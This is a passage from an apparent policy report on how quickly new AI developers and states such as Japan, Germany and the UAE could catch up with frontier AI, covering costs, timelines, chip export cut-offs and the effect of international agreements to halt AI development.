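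The UAE's effort is the only one in this group that a state ran directly. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi was training large language models by 2022 and released Falcon 180B in September 2023. The institute itself ranked the model between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model's size and amount of training data imply that training took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

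That is also slightly more than DeepSeek used fifteen months later for V3, which was far better than GPT-4. So Falcon's compute was enough to train a much stronger model once better methods existed. But the institute's later Falcon models were much smaller, and it stopped competing with the leading models. A university in Abu Dhabi has continued with the K2 series, including a 70-billion-parameter base model trained from scratch in 2025. This shows more skill than adapting Qwen did, but no UAE model has come near the frontier. In October 2026 no model with downloadable weights, including the Falcon and K2 families and Mistral's open models, scored above 32 on the Intelligence Index.

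### The record so far

The table gives each program's closest approach to its target. For the AI developers, "near" means within about five months of the frontier.

| Program | Start | Closest approach | Time taken | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | August 1945 | First test, August 1949 | 4.0 years | Hydrogen bomb three years after the United States |
| French bomb | December 1954 | First test, February 1960 | 5.1 years | Hydrogen bomb almost 16 years after |
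| Chinese bomb | January 1955 | First test, October 1964 | 9.8 years | Hydrogen bomb almost 15 years after |
| German bomb | 1939 | No working reactor | Never | Army gave up the project in 1942 |
| Swedish bomb | Late 1940s | Design work, little plutonium | Never | Renounced in 1968 |
| xAI | March 2023 | First place, July 2025 | 2.3 years | Fell back, returned in August 2026, fell back again |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Near, January 2025 | 1.5 years | 26 points behind the leader in October 2026 |
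| Meta's restart | June 2025 | Near, April 2026 | 0.8 years | Third in September 2026, then further back |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Near, July 2024 | 1.3 years | Almost 18 months behind by February 2026 |
| UAE (Falcon) | About 2022 | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, September 2023 | Never | Moved to smaller models |

### Who closed the gap and who stayed level

In the nuclear cases, the successful governments all built plants for fissile material and kept funding them through delays. China did so despite a famine and the loss of its main supplier. Scientific talent doesn't explain which countries succeeded, since Germany had more of it in 1939 than China had in 1955.

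Money and chips matter in AI too, but they explain less. xAI and Meta had far more of both than Mistral and got closer to the frontier. DeepSeek did nearly as well with less compute than either. xAI fell badly behind in early 2026 despite owning some of the largest clusters in the world. The most plausible common factor is an experienced team that could run many experiments and release a new model every few months. Mistral had such a team, but not the compute to keep up once costs rose. The UAE had money and chips but didn't follow Falcon 180B with a larger model.

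None of the AI latecomers stayed level with the leaders for long. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third. Meta appeared among the best models for their price, but not among the most capable.

A state that matched the best model in the world and then lost its funding could be more than a year behind the frontier about a year later. Grok 4 led Epoch AI's index in July 2025 with 147 points. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the top score had reached 166 by autumn 2026.

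Rankings also change too quickly to settle whether a company has succeeded in catching up. In June 2026 Leicht cited xAI and Meta as companies struggling near the frontier. A month later Artificial Analysis (2026) counted both among six developers with models above 50 points, when the leader had 60. By November neither was in the top group.

### Test scores that flatter followers

The October revision of the Intelligence Index is the most direct evidence that test scores overstate how close followers are to the leader. Artificial Analysis changed its tests so that, for the first time, most of the index used questions or answers that developers could not see. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight developer grew from 3 points to 12.

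Meta similarly fell further behind the leader on the new version. On October 13, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported that Meta's new top model scored 56 points on the old version, two behind the leader. Two weeks later, on the new version, the leader had 58 and the best model from outside Anthropic and OpenAI had 50, so Meta's was at least eight behind. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) had warned at the launch that independent tests had yet to confirm Meta's claims.

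Some of this shift occurs because the new version also gives more weight to scientific work, where the leaders are especially strong. But Meta's own research suggests another reason a follower might do worse on unfamiliar problems. It found that training on particular tasks improves performance on other tasks more when the underlying model is larger and stronger. A developer can therefore train a weaker base model to score well without giving it the same general ability.

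Other measures favor different developers. Stanford HAI reports ratings from March 2026 based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. xAI came second, eight points behind Anthropic, which means that people prefer Anthropic's answer to xAI's 51 percent of the time. DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic, which raises that figure to 61 percent. By this measure nearly everyone has caught up, but that mostly shows that ordinary questions no longer separate the best models from the rest.

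### Other reasons for caution

The set leaves out most failures, because companies that give up early leave few public records. One visible failure is Inflection AI, which raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and claimed in March 2024 that its latest model was close to GPT-4. Within two weeks of that claim, Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff.

Many latecomers also caught up faster by borrowing from the leaders. The Soviet Union received atomic bomb secrets from the spy Klaus Fuchs. AI latecomers have used published methods, hired from rivals and, in DeepSeek's case, allegedly distilled a rival's models. A new program could borrow from more open models than xAI could in 2023, but the leaders now publish less and restrict more.

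Reaching the frontier took less compute in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 24 times as much compute as training GPT-4. But reaching a fixed level of capability now takes much less compute than it did, and R1 beat GPT-4's score with about a fifth as much. The record of these companies therefore overstates how quickly a state could match the leaders, though it may understate how quickly one could build an adequate substitute.

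Finally, xAI, Meta and Mistral could buy any chip they could pay for, and no government tried to stop them. DeepSeek is the only developer in the table that had to work around export controls. It used chips it had bought before the rules and weaker versions that Nvidia made for China.

### The range the record supports

The successful cases suggest that a well-funded new developer with unrestricted access to chips needs 18 to 28 months to get near the frontier. Mistral was a little faster, but the frontier was cheaper to reach then, and Mistral couldn't stay there. Meta took nine months, but it was a giant company recovering its position, so its time shouldn't be used as a model for a country without a leading laboratory. The bomb programs took four to ten years, mostly because their governments had to build an industry first. A state that has to build its own data centers, or loses its chip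 supplier, could be closer to that range.

These times come from programs that succeeded. Four of the five AI developers came near the frontier at least once, and the one that never did was the only one a state ran directly. The five are not a random sample of serious attempts, but even if they were, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 28 to 99 percent.

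The record is more useful for spotting implausible estimates than for producing a precise one. A forecast of under 18 months for a country with no experienced team would need a good explanation, since xAI took 28 months with money, well-known recruits and no need for legislative approval. Leicht's guess of about two years for a coalition of governments would also be faster than xAI. That is possible because the coalition could rent chips at the start, whereas xAI waited 18 months for its first large cluster. But it assumes that several governments could work together faster than a company led by one billionaire who wanted to move quickly.

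## Estimating the time and cost for Japan, Germany and the United Arab Emirates

How long a crash program takes to catch up depends on its critical path, the longest chain of stages in which each has to wait for the one before. Adding up every delay would overestimate the time, because some of the work overlaps. For example, a government can recruit researchers while builders prepare a data center, but it can't train a model until the chips have power.

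### The critical path

Once a government has the money and legal powers, it can recruit researchers, order chips and prepare a site with power at the same time. The first recruits can run experiments on rented chips or public supercomputers while they wait. The main work starts only when the program has both a large cluster and enough people to use it. The team then works in sequence, training a first model, finding out what is wrong with it, and training better ones until it catches up with the frontier.

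Speeding up one stage therefore helps only until another becomes the slowest. If the cluster takes 28 months and the team takes 18, halving the recruitment time saves no time overall. Cutting the cluster's time to 12 months saves ten months, not 16, because the team would still not be ready until month 18.

Money can do little to shorten the last stages of a crash program. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how far a national program could speed up American AI. They assumed that the final training run would last 100 days, and warned that the experiments needed before a much larger run also take time. They think this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than the company expected.

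A short formula combines the stages. Let *C* be the months until the first large cluster runs, *P* the months until the core team is in place, and *F* the further months until the team finishes its first model. That model is *B* months behind the frontier. If the program then advances *r* times as fast as the frontier, it gains *r* − 1 months on the frontier every month. The catch-up time is:

***T* = max(*C*, *P*) + *F* + *B* / (*r* − 1)**

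| Assumption | Fast case | Slow case | Whose assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C*, first large cluster | Differs by country | Differs by country | Given under each country |
| *P*, about 150 senior researchers | 12 months | 24 months | Author's; the number of people is Leicht's |
| *F*, first model | 4 months | 6 months | Author's reading of "within months" in Leicht |
| *B*, first model's lag | 3 months | 6 months | Author's reading of "a few months" in Leicht |
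| *r*, pace relative to the frontier | 1.5 | 1.2 | Author's |

Once the cluster and the team are ready, the program takes another 10 months in the fast case and 36 in the slow one. xAI set a precedent for the fast case when it topped one ranking 10 months after its first large cluster started running. If *r* is 1 or less, the program never catches up.

Unlike the earlier compute formula, this one measures progress in capability, so a team that uses its chips well can catch up with the leader before it has as many chips.

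### Leicht's budget, item by item

Leicht's June 2026 essay has the most detailed public budget for such a program. The budget covers a coalition of countries over four years.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | 275–300 |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers until those are ready | 25 |
| Electricity, grid improvements and power plants | 13 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
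| People | 65 |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Political compensation | 80 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

The largest item looks about right, at $92,000 to $100,000 per chip including the data center. Colossus 2 cost about $36 billion and would hold about 430,000 chips if each used as much power as its first ones, which comes to about $84,000 per chip. Leicht expects the project to pay more than American companies do, because it would be new to building data centers and would be buying in a crowded market.

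Leicht's energy estimate is probably too low. A constant load of 5 gigawatts uses about 44 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost roughly $3 billion at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour. Leicht budgets the same amount for all four years of electricity. The other $10 billion, for the grid and power plants, is more plausible, since Berg and Ho put the cost of 7.4 gigawatts of gas plants at about $8 billion. Tripling the electricity budget would raise the total cost by only about 1 percent.

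The political compensation is meant to keep voters and industries from turning against the project. It would protect households from higher electricity prices, subsidize power for industry, and pay people who lose out from AI and regions that host data centers. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes", but notes that governments spent hundreds of billions protecting their economies from Covid and the energy crisis.

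Leicht expects a first rudimentary model within months of the first clusters coming online, and a frontier model perhaps two years after the program starts if things go well. Progress would be much slower without American chips and coding agents. He says he is no expert on chips or data centers and claims only that his estimates are the right order of magnitude. He also doubts that any of this will happen, and invites skeptical readers to treat the plan as proof that it could never work.

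Spending would have to continue after the program caught up. Leicht estimates that a frontier model is useful for about three months before it needs a successor. American companies pay for the next model out of sales to a huge market. A state laboratory would not have such a market at first, so governments would have to keep subsidizing it.

In an interview later that month, Leicht estimated that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost, or 40 percent of the original budget per year. That may be too low, because CFG finds that the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5-fold every year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since much of Leicht's budget goes on salaries and compensation that needn't rise as fast, but the gap between them is large.

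### Other cost estimates

The Oxford blueprint gives much smaller sums because it estimates the cost of single projects. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of the leading training run would rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. A company may pay for several of each in a year. If their trend continued, a program that bought one leading cluster every year from 2027 to 2030 would spend about $145 billion, half of what Leicht allows for chips and data centers.

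Spending has already exceeded these projections. The blueprint projected that the leading cluster of 2026 would cost $5.7 billion, but Colossus 2 cost about six times that. Some of the rival forecasts in its notes were closer, including one that clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. Even with their own low projections, Abecassis and colleagues concluded that no middle power could sustain a frontier program alone without something like a wartime economy.

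Two other estimates are closer to Leicht's. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts a joint effort by middle powers in robotics and industrial AI at several hundred billion dollars over several years, and finds that the most plausible European and national sources could now provide only tens of billions. Its target is easier than Leicht's in that it does not require matching the best American models, but the sum also covers deploying AI in industry.

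### What each country would have to pay

Leicht's budget averages about $125 billion a year. Berg and Ho calculate that the Manhattan Project at its peak cost 0.4 percent of American GDP, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy, and the Apollo moon program about 0.8 percent. A country with a smaller economy would have to spend a much larger share of its GDP to match Leicht's budget.

Noetra, the Japanese project that has ordered 27,500 Nvidia chips, is a reasonable guide to the cost of an adequate substitute. *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026) reports that the project has $2.4 billion of public money to last until March 2027. Applying that sum to all three countries as a yearly cost is this report's assumption, and the figures for the UAE's economy and Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds are rough.

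| | Japan | Germany | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $4.5 trillion | $5.3 trillion | About $0.6 trillion |
| Frontier program, share of GDP | 2.8% | 2.3% | 21% |
| Public funds | National budget, about $760 billion a year | Federal budget, about $610 billion a year | Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds, about $1.7 trillion in total |
| Frontier program, yearly share of those funds | 16% | 20% | 7% |
| Adequate substitute, share of GDP | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.4% |
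| Adequate substitute, yearly share of those funds | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A country acting alone could lower the cost to roughly $100 billion a year by leaving out the company purchases and the political compensation. But most of its national budget is already committed to pensions, health and debt payments, so it would have to borrow the money.

Germany has borrowed on about the scale such a program would need, although Leicht insists that no single country could carry one out. In 2025 it created a special fund of €500 billion for infrastructure, which is more than Leicht's total. That fund is spread over twelve years and committed to other purposes, so a German program would need a second fund of about the same size, spread over a third of the time. That would be very hard politically, but Germany could finance it.

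If Germany and Japan spent the same share of GDP as the United States spent on Apollo, Germany would spend about $43 billion a year and Japan about $36 billion. Either amount is less than OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 and would buy roughly one site like Colossus 2 each year. A program of that size would struggle to advance faster than the frontier unless its team were unusually efficient.

### What the estimates assume about substitutes and chip sales

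The three country estimates share some further assumptions made by the author. The fast case for an adequate substitute allows three months to adapt an open-weight model to national needs and test it. The slow case assumes the government doesn't trust foreign weights and trains its own model from scratch. It allows a year to assemble a small team and a year for experiments and training, using about as much compute as Moonshot would have needed for Kimi K2.5 and the experiments behind it.

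"Cut off" means that the United States stops new chip sales and rentals on the day of the decision, while chips already in Japan, Germany or the United Arab Emirates keep running. The estimates for the public frontier while sales continue assume that the government pays for a program on Leicht's scale and that the program eventually succeeds.

A cut-off is a serious possibility. Brookings expects that Washington could respond to a much milder joint effort with licence conditions on chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts and pressure through security ties. It cites a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains that Japan and the EU have both signed. The draft bars signatories from also joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. It was aimed immediately at a Chinese organization, and Reuters could not establish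 whether it would be sent, but the wording is broad enough to cover a rival AI program.

### Japan

| Target | Chip sales continue | Chip sales cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate substitute | 3–24 months | 3–31 months |
| Public frontier | 23–60 months | Six years or more, if ever |

Japan has a head start because it has already ordered its first large cluster. The Taiwanese report *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (蕃新聞, 2026) says the site in Sakai, near Osaka, should be finished in 2028, which is 13 to 24 months after December 2026. Noetra's 44 corporate investors want a model for robots and factories, so the estimate rests on the author's assumption that the government could redirect the cluster to a general model. The companies might well resist.

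In the fast case, the program waits 13 months for the cluster and catches up after ten more months of work, for a total of 23 months. The recruits arrive after 12 months, so opening the site early would save only a month. In the slow case, the cluster and the team are both ready after 24 months, and the program catches up after 60.

Japan's main bottleneck is getting enough chips after the first cluster. Noetra's cluster could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 80 days, enough to match the frontier of mid-2025. But it has only about a fourteenth of the compute that Epoch AI expected the largest training run to use by late 2027. Japan would have to add many more such clusters while its team was still learning to use the first, or find methods that need as little compute as DeepSeek's.

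Its present budget is far too small for that. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that the government has promised up to ¥1 trillion over five years and will release later payments only if the project makes progress. The whole sum is less than a third of what Abecassis and colleagues projected for one leading cluster in 2028. Noetra plans to publish its first base model by March 2027, which will give outsiders an early sign of how good the team is.

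If Washington cut off sales now, the Noetra chips would never arrive. Japan could still adapt an open-weight model in three months. Training its own on the public ABCI 3.0 machine would take about 40 weeks of computing, compared with ten on Germany's JUPITER, which adds seven months to the slow case. To reach the frontier, Japan would have to wait for chips from Rapidus. This would take nearly six years, allowing four years for domestic AI processors, one to build a cluster and ten months to catch up with a leader that had been buying Nvidia's chips throughout.

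A later cut-off would do less damage. If it came after the delivery of Noetra's chips, Japan would keep nearly eight times JUPITER's computing power. A government that expected a cut-off would therefore want to receive its chips before announcing its ambitions. Brookings suggests that middle powers should jointly buy and stockpile advanced chips for the same reason, although it concedes that this would not close the gap with the frontier.

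### Germany

| Target | Chip sales continue | Chip sales cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate substitute | 3–24 months | 3–24 months |
| Public frontier | 25–84 months | Not reached |

Germany has no comparable cluster on order for a national program. The estimate includes two to six months for the government to get the money and emergency powers, which is the author's judgment, and then 13 to 42 months to build a first large cluster. The 42-month figure is the typical German wait reported by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They also calculated that American data centers running on their own gas power took an average of 13 months, compared with 25 months for those that relied on the grid.

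The author assumes that an emergency law and an old industrial site would let Germany match the American average for gas-powered sites. This is optimistic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves use 18 months for such sites in the United States, because turbines have become scarcer and their sample probably favors fast projects.

Adding the remaining stages gives 25 months in the fast case and 84 in the slow one. Power is the bottleneck. In the slow case the researchers would be ready after two years but would have to use rented chips for another two, and some would probably have left by then. The program would also eventually need more power than a first site of 100 or 200 megawatts could supply, and Berg and Ho note that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build.

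In Germany's current effort, SPRIND will choose up to three competition winners in autumn 2028, and each should then be ready to raise about €1 billion. The fast case would end at about the same time, so a government running a crash program could not wait for the result. It would have to pick teams from the competition at the start of the program and put them on a common project.

Borrowing through the EU would be slower than borrowing at home. Brookings notes that every member state must agree to changes to the EU's long-term budget and its sources of revenue. It also expects lawsuits over any new common debt for strategic purposes.

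A chip cut-off would hardly affect a German substitute, because JUPITER has enough compute for one, but it would keep Germany from reaching the frontier. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations would be possible by 2030, and JUPITER would need almost 700 years to complete it. Germany has no factory for leading AI chips, so it would have to wait for the United States to lift the cut-off.

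### The United Arab Emirates

| Target | Chip sales continue | Chip sales cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate substitute | 3–24 months | 3–36 months |
| Public frontier | 22–70 months | Not reached |

The UAE could have the earliest cluster of the three, because the first stage of the Abu Dhabi campus is due to open by the end of 2026. The fast case rests on the author's assumption that the government could negotiate the use of that capacity within six months, which would need the consent of the American partners and Washington. The slow case assumes that they refuse and that the UAE has to build a separate site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the typical wait at 22 months, or 34 months in their long-war scenario.

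The wait could be longer. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, cites a Reuters report that the country is replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that the war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, where building materials arrive, and may make it harder to attract grid engineers and construction managers.

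The same danger may put off AI researchers, and the time needed to recruit them is the bottleneck in the fast case. The cluster would be ready after six months, but assembling the core team would take 12, and catching up another ten. The UAE therefore gains almost nothing from building quickly unless it can also recruit faster than Japan or Germany. It has the money to do so, and few voters who could object to paying a researcher tens of millions of dollars.

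The UAE's sovereign funds could pay for the program for a while, but four years would use up about 30 percent of Abu Dhabi's funds, and much of what they own would be hard to sell quickly. Power would also become a constraint as the program grew, because the full campus would need about a quarter of the country's electricity.

A cut-off would hurt the UAE most, because the people who run its best chips answer to American companies. The UAE could seize the chips, but it would be turning against the United States, which it needs for protection from Iran. The estimate assumes that the UAE would not seize them and would have to train its own model on older, smaller clusters, so the slow case for a substitute is 36 months.

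Saudi Arabia's larger economy would lower the cost of a frontier program to about 9.5 percent of GDP, but it is similarly dependent on American chips. IT Business Net's press release *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026) identifies 467 megawatts as the figure that matters, well below the gigawatts in the headlines.

### Which assumption matters most

In the fast cases, the three countries would reach the public frontier in 22 to 25 months, within the 18 to 28 months that successful AI companies needed. The estimates are close because recruitment and training take up most of the time and last equally long in each case. The slow cases differ by two years, mainly because some countries would wait longer for a cluster.

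The next table starts from a middle case in which Germany catches up in 45 months. Getting the money takes four months, building the cluster 24, recruiting the team 18 and training a first model five. That model is four months behind the frontier when it is finished, and the program advances a third faster than the frontier. The author chose all these middle values. Each row changes one of them, first to its fast value and then to its slow value.

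| Assumption changed | Fast value | Slow value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the cluster | 35 months | 63 months | 28 months |
| Pace relative to the frontier | 41 months | 53 months | 12 months |
| First model's lag | 42 months | 51 months | 9 months |
| Money and legal powers | 43 months | 47 months | 4 months |
| Time to the first model | 44 months | 46 months | 2 months |
| Recruiting the team | 45 months | 45 months | None |

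Within these ranges, Germany's timeline depends most on how long it takes to build the cluster. Recruitment doesn't affect it, because the team is ready before the cluster even in the slow case. The completion date of Japan's cluster is more certain, so Japan's timeline depends most on the pace of progress.

But the range assumed for the relative pace is narrow, and the result changes sharply outside it. The German program would need 73 months if it advanced only 10% faster than the frontier, and it would never catch up if it advanced at the same speed. No other assumption in the table can prevent a program from catching up, so the relative pace is the one to examine first.

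Several of the other uncertainties affect the program's pace of progress. A program with fewer chips than its rivals runs fewer experiments, and one without the best coding agents gets less out of each researcher. A chip cut-off probably makes the pace much slower than the frontier's, which is why it has a large effect on the estimates for reaching the frontier and little effect on those for a substitute.

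The values of 1.2 and 1.5 have little support, since xAI and Meta both fell back after gaining on the frontier. If a state laboratory could at best keep pace with Anthropic, every estimate of when it would reach the frontier with chip sales should be "never".

### Catch-up dates and the automation of AI research

A program that began in December 2026 would end between October 2028 and January 2029 in the fast cases, and between December 2031 and December 2033 in the slow ones. Whether the frontier would still be advancing at its present pace by then depends on when AI takes over AI research.

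Some forecasters expect that to happen before even the fast cases end. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had previously expected it to take longer, wrote that AI would match those researchers within a couple of years.

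If they are right, a program that advances one and a half times as fast as today's frontier would not be fast enough. If automation doubled the leaders' pace, for example, the program would advance at three-quarters of their speed and fall further behind every month.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a debate on November 27, he gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If full automation arrives in 2040, all three countries would have finished at least six years before it, even in their slow cases.

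That comparison favors the latecomers more than it appears to, because AI can speed up research long before it automates all of it, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest. If that speedup continues, the program's pace relative to the frontier will fall years before full automation, whichever forecaster is right.

Automation could also help the program. An open-weight model that could do the work of a senior researcher would remove the recruitment bottleneck, and it might appear only a few months after the first closed model with that ability. A state with plenty of chips could then run thousands of automated researchers. But the leaders would have had better ones for months, on far more chips, and developers might not release the weights of such a model. Japan would be the best placed of the three countries to benefit, if Noetra's chips had arrived by then.

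An adapted substitute would be ready by March 2027, before nearly all of the predicted dates. A substitute that a state trained from scratch might not be ready until the end of 2028, and the AI Futures Project expects the best systems to be far more capable than it by then.

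## Effects on an agreement to slow or halt AI development

A state that starts a crash program today must catch up with leading companies that keep improving their models. If the United States and China agreed to stop training better models, the frontier would stop advancing, and states with little hope of reaching it today might be able to.

### Would a halt help latecomers?

The worry is that a halt stops progress at the frontier while chips and training methods keep spreading to other countries. Catch-up times would then shrink, and the leading states would increasingly fear being overtaken by a state outside the agreement, until they cheated or left.

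Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed draft of such an agreement, a full treaty text titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without binding anyone else, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

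The country estimates give a similar result. In their formula, a halt changes only the last stage, in which the program closes the first model's lag of *B* months. This takes *B* / *r* months instead of *B* / (*r* − 1), where *r* is the program's pace relative to the frontier's pace before the halt. The table assumes that the program starts on the day of the halt and can keep buying chips.

| Country | Frontier keeps advancing | Frontier frozen |
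|---|---|---|
| Japan | 23–60 months | 19–35 months |
| Germany | 25–84 months | 21–59 months |
| UAE | 22–70 months | 18–45 months |

The freeze shortens catch-up by four months in the fast cases and 25 months in the slow ones. It matters most for a program that would otherwise fail. A laboratory that could only match the leaders' pre-freeze pace would never catch up if they kept advancing, but after a freeze it would close a four-month gap in four months.

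A latecomer that reached the frozen frontier would have nobody left to imitate, so going further would require original research, probably by a less experienced team than the leaders had. Nobody knows how much research that would take. Scher and colleagues call the distance from today's frontier to superintelligence unclear.

Better methods would also help latecomers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. Germany's JUPITER would need 20 months for a training run the size of Grok 4's. After two years of progress at that rate, it could reach the same capability in about ten weeks, and after four years in about a week.

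A halt would slow this trend, because the leading companies do much of the research behind it. But it could also leave their researchers looking for other work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Leicht's coalition would need about 150 senior researchers. When the Soviet Union collapsed, governments faced a similar danger, and in 1994 they set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

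An agreement could try to block latecomers as well by controlling chips and research everywhere. For chips, this would mostly work. Even with the frontier frozen, a state without new chips would have to rely on the machines it already had, and those wear out.

Research is much harder to control. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously contribute much to AI research. They warned that once models did, an agreement would have to regulate how models were used as well as how developers trained them. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. A state outside the agreement could use downloaded models for the same kind of research, and others would find this very hard to detect.

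Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think a leading state's fear of being overtaken is dangerous even when it is mistaken. Scholars since Thucydides have seen uneven growth in power as a cause of war. AI capability is harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles, so rivals can easily disagree about who is ahead.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state would race whatever the others did. If the race is a trust dilemma, good evidence that others are holding back could sustain an agreement. But the evidence would have to cover every state able to race, because an uninspected third state could undermine an agreement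 between two leaders that trusted each other.

This matters more the longer a halt lasts. None of the estimates above is shorter than 18 months, so a one-year pause would end before any of the three countries caught up. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, which would give almost any rich state enough time to catch up.

### If restraint collapsed

If development resumed, the leaders would still have the best models. They would also have most of the world's chips, because the draft agreement lets members keep chips to run existing AI. A latecomer would again have to catch up with models that keep improving, and if it had not yet bought its chips, it would have to compete with the leaders for them.

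The leaders would need time to restart because they would have to reassemble teams and move chips back to training. Whether they stayed ahead would depend on their warning time, which is the time from when a program is detected to when it reaches its target. Suppose restarting takes six months. If the leaders discovered a German program 15 months before it reached the frozen frontier, they would have made nine months of new progress by then. If they discovered it only three months before, Germany would catch up to the frozen frontier three months before they had restarted.

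Good monitoring therefore weakens the case for breaking an agreement early, because a leader that expects ample warning can wait. If it expects no warning, it may want to keep a secret program of its own.

### What the drafts provide for outside states

The Scher draft would ban the largest training runs. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", which borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let them continue under inspection by an international AI agency. The frontier would keep advancing under Belfield's plan, so only the Scher draft raises the problem that states outside the frontier would have a fixed level of capability to catch up to.

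| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Members' training runs | Banned above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Allowed under safeguards |
| New AI chips for outside states | Presumption of denial | No large quantities of leading chips |
| Use of chips in member states | Monitored, and members could ban outsiders from it | Not the focus of the plan |
| Way back in | Join and accept monitoring | Comply with the agency's safeguards |
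| Response if an outside state builds anyway | Sanctions first, then sabotage or military action as a last resort | Continued denial of chips |

Moonshot used nearly six times the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train Kimi K2.5, so a state that trained its own adequate substitute on that scale would break the rule. Members would also need authorization to sell outsiders ordinary chips made with 28-nanometer or finer processes, which would affect cars and phones as well as AI.

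Few countries with economies like Germany's or Japan's would willingly accept those terms, so the more likely problem is a member that hedges and then leaves. The Scher draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A state that obeyed would start its program with almost nothing. A state that had decided to race might well refuse, which seems to be why the draft provides for military action against former members.

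Belfield relies more on how quickly chips become outdated. This works well while the frontier is moving, but less well if it is frozen, because states can still use old chips to reach a fixed level of capability. Belfield expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent restrictions, and admits that controls encourage states to make their own chips or find methods that need less compute.

Some latent states could also prevent either plan from working. Belfield lists the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the countries whose cooperation matters most, because they control the supply chain. But under the Scher draft, only the United States and China would sit on the executive council at first. Japan could reasonably demand a seat in return for helping to enforce the rules, and the draft allows for members with special leverage.

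### What is visible from outside, and when

A large new data center is hard to hide because satellites can detect its heat and equipment. Chip orders and departing researchers would also reveal a program. Scher and colleagues propose sending inspectors to aluminum smelters as well, since smelters use enough power to conceal a data center. Old smelters are among the quickest sites to convert, so a state running a crash program would have reason to use the places that inspectors would check first.

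Much of the remaining work leaves few outward signs. A small team can study algorithms on ordinary computers, adapt an open-weight model or distill a foreign one. Switching a cluster from serving users to training a model barely changes how it looks from a satellite.

The next table shows how detection depends on size. The training times assume efficient, low-precision arithmetic, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast as in the JUPITER estimates.

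| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Ease of finding it | Time to reach the draft's limit | Time for a run the size of Kimi K2.5's | Draft's deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 16 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 1.2 days | 7 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 10 weeks | Day 10 |
| 100 | Difficult | 4 months | Almost 2 years | Day 100 |
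| 16 | Very difficult | 2 years | 12 years | Year 2 |

The clusters that are hardest to find are mostly too slow to matter, but foreign intelligence services might miss a cluster of around 1,000 H100-equivalents, which is large enough to train a useful model. Such a cluster could repeat Kimi's final run in ten weeks. If the project also needed experiments that took nine times as much compute as the run, it would take just under two years in total. The resulting model would not reach the frontier of December 2026, but training it would still breach the agreement.

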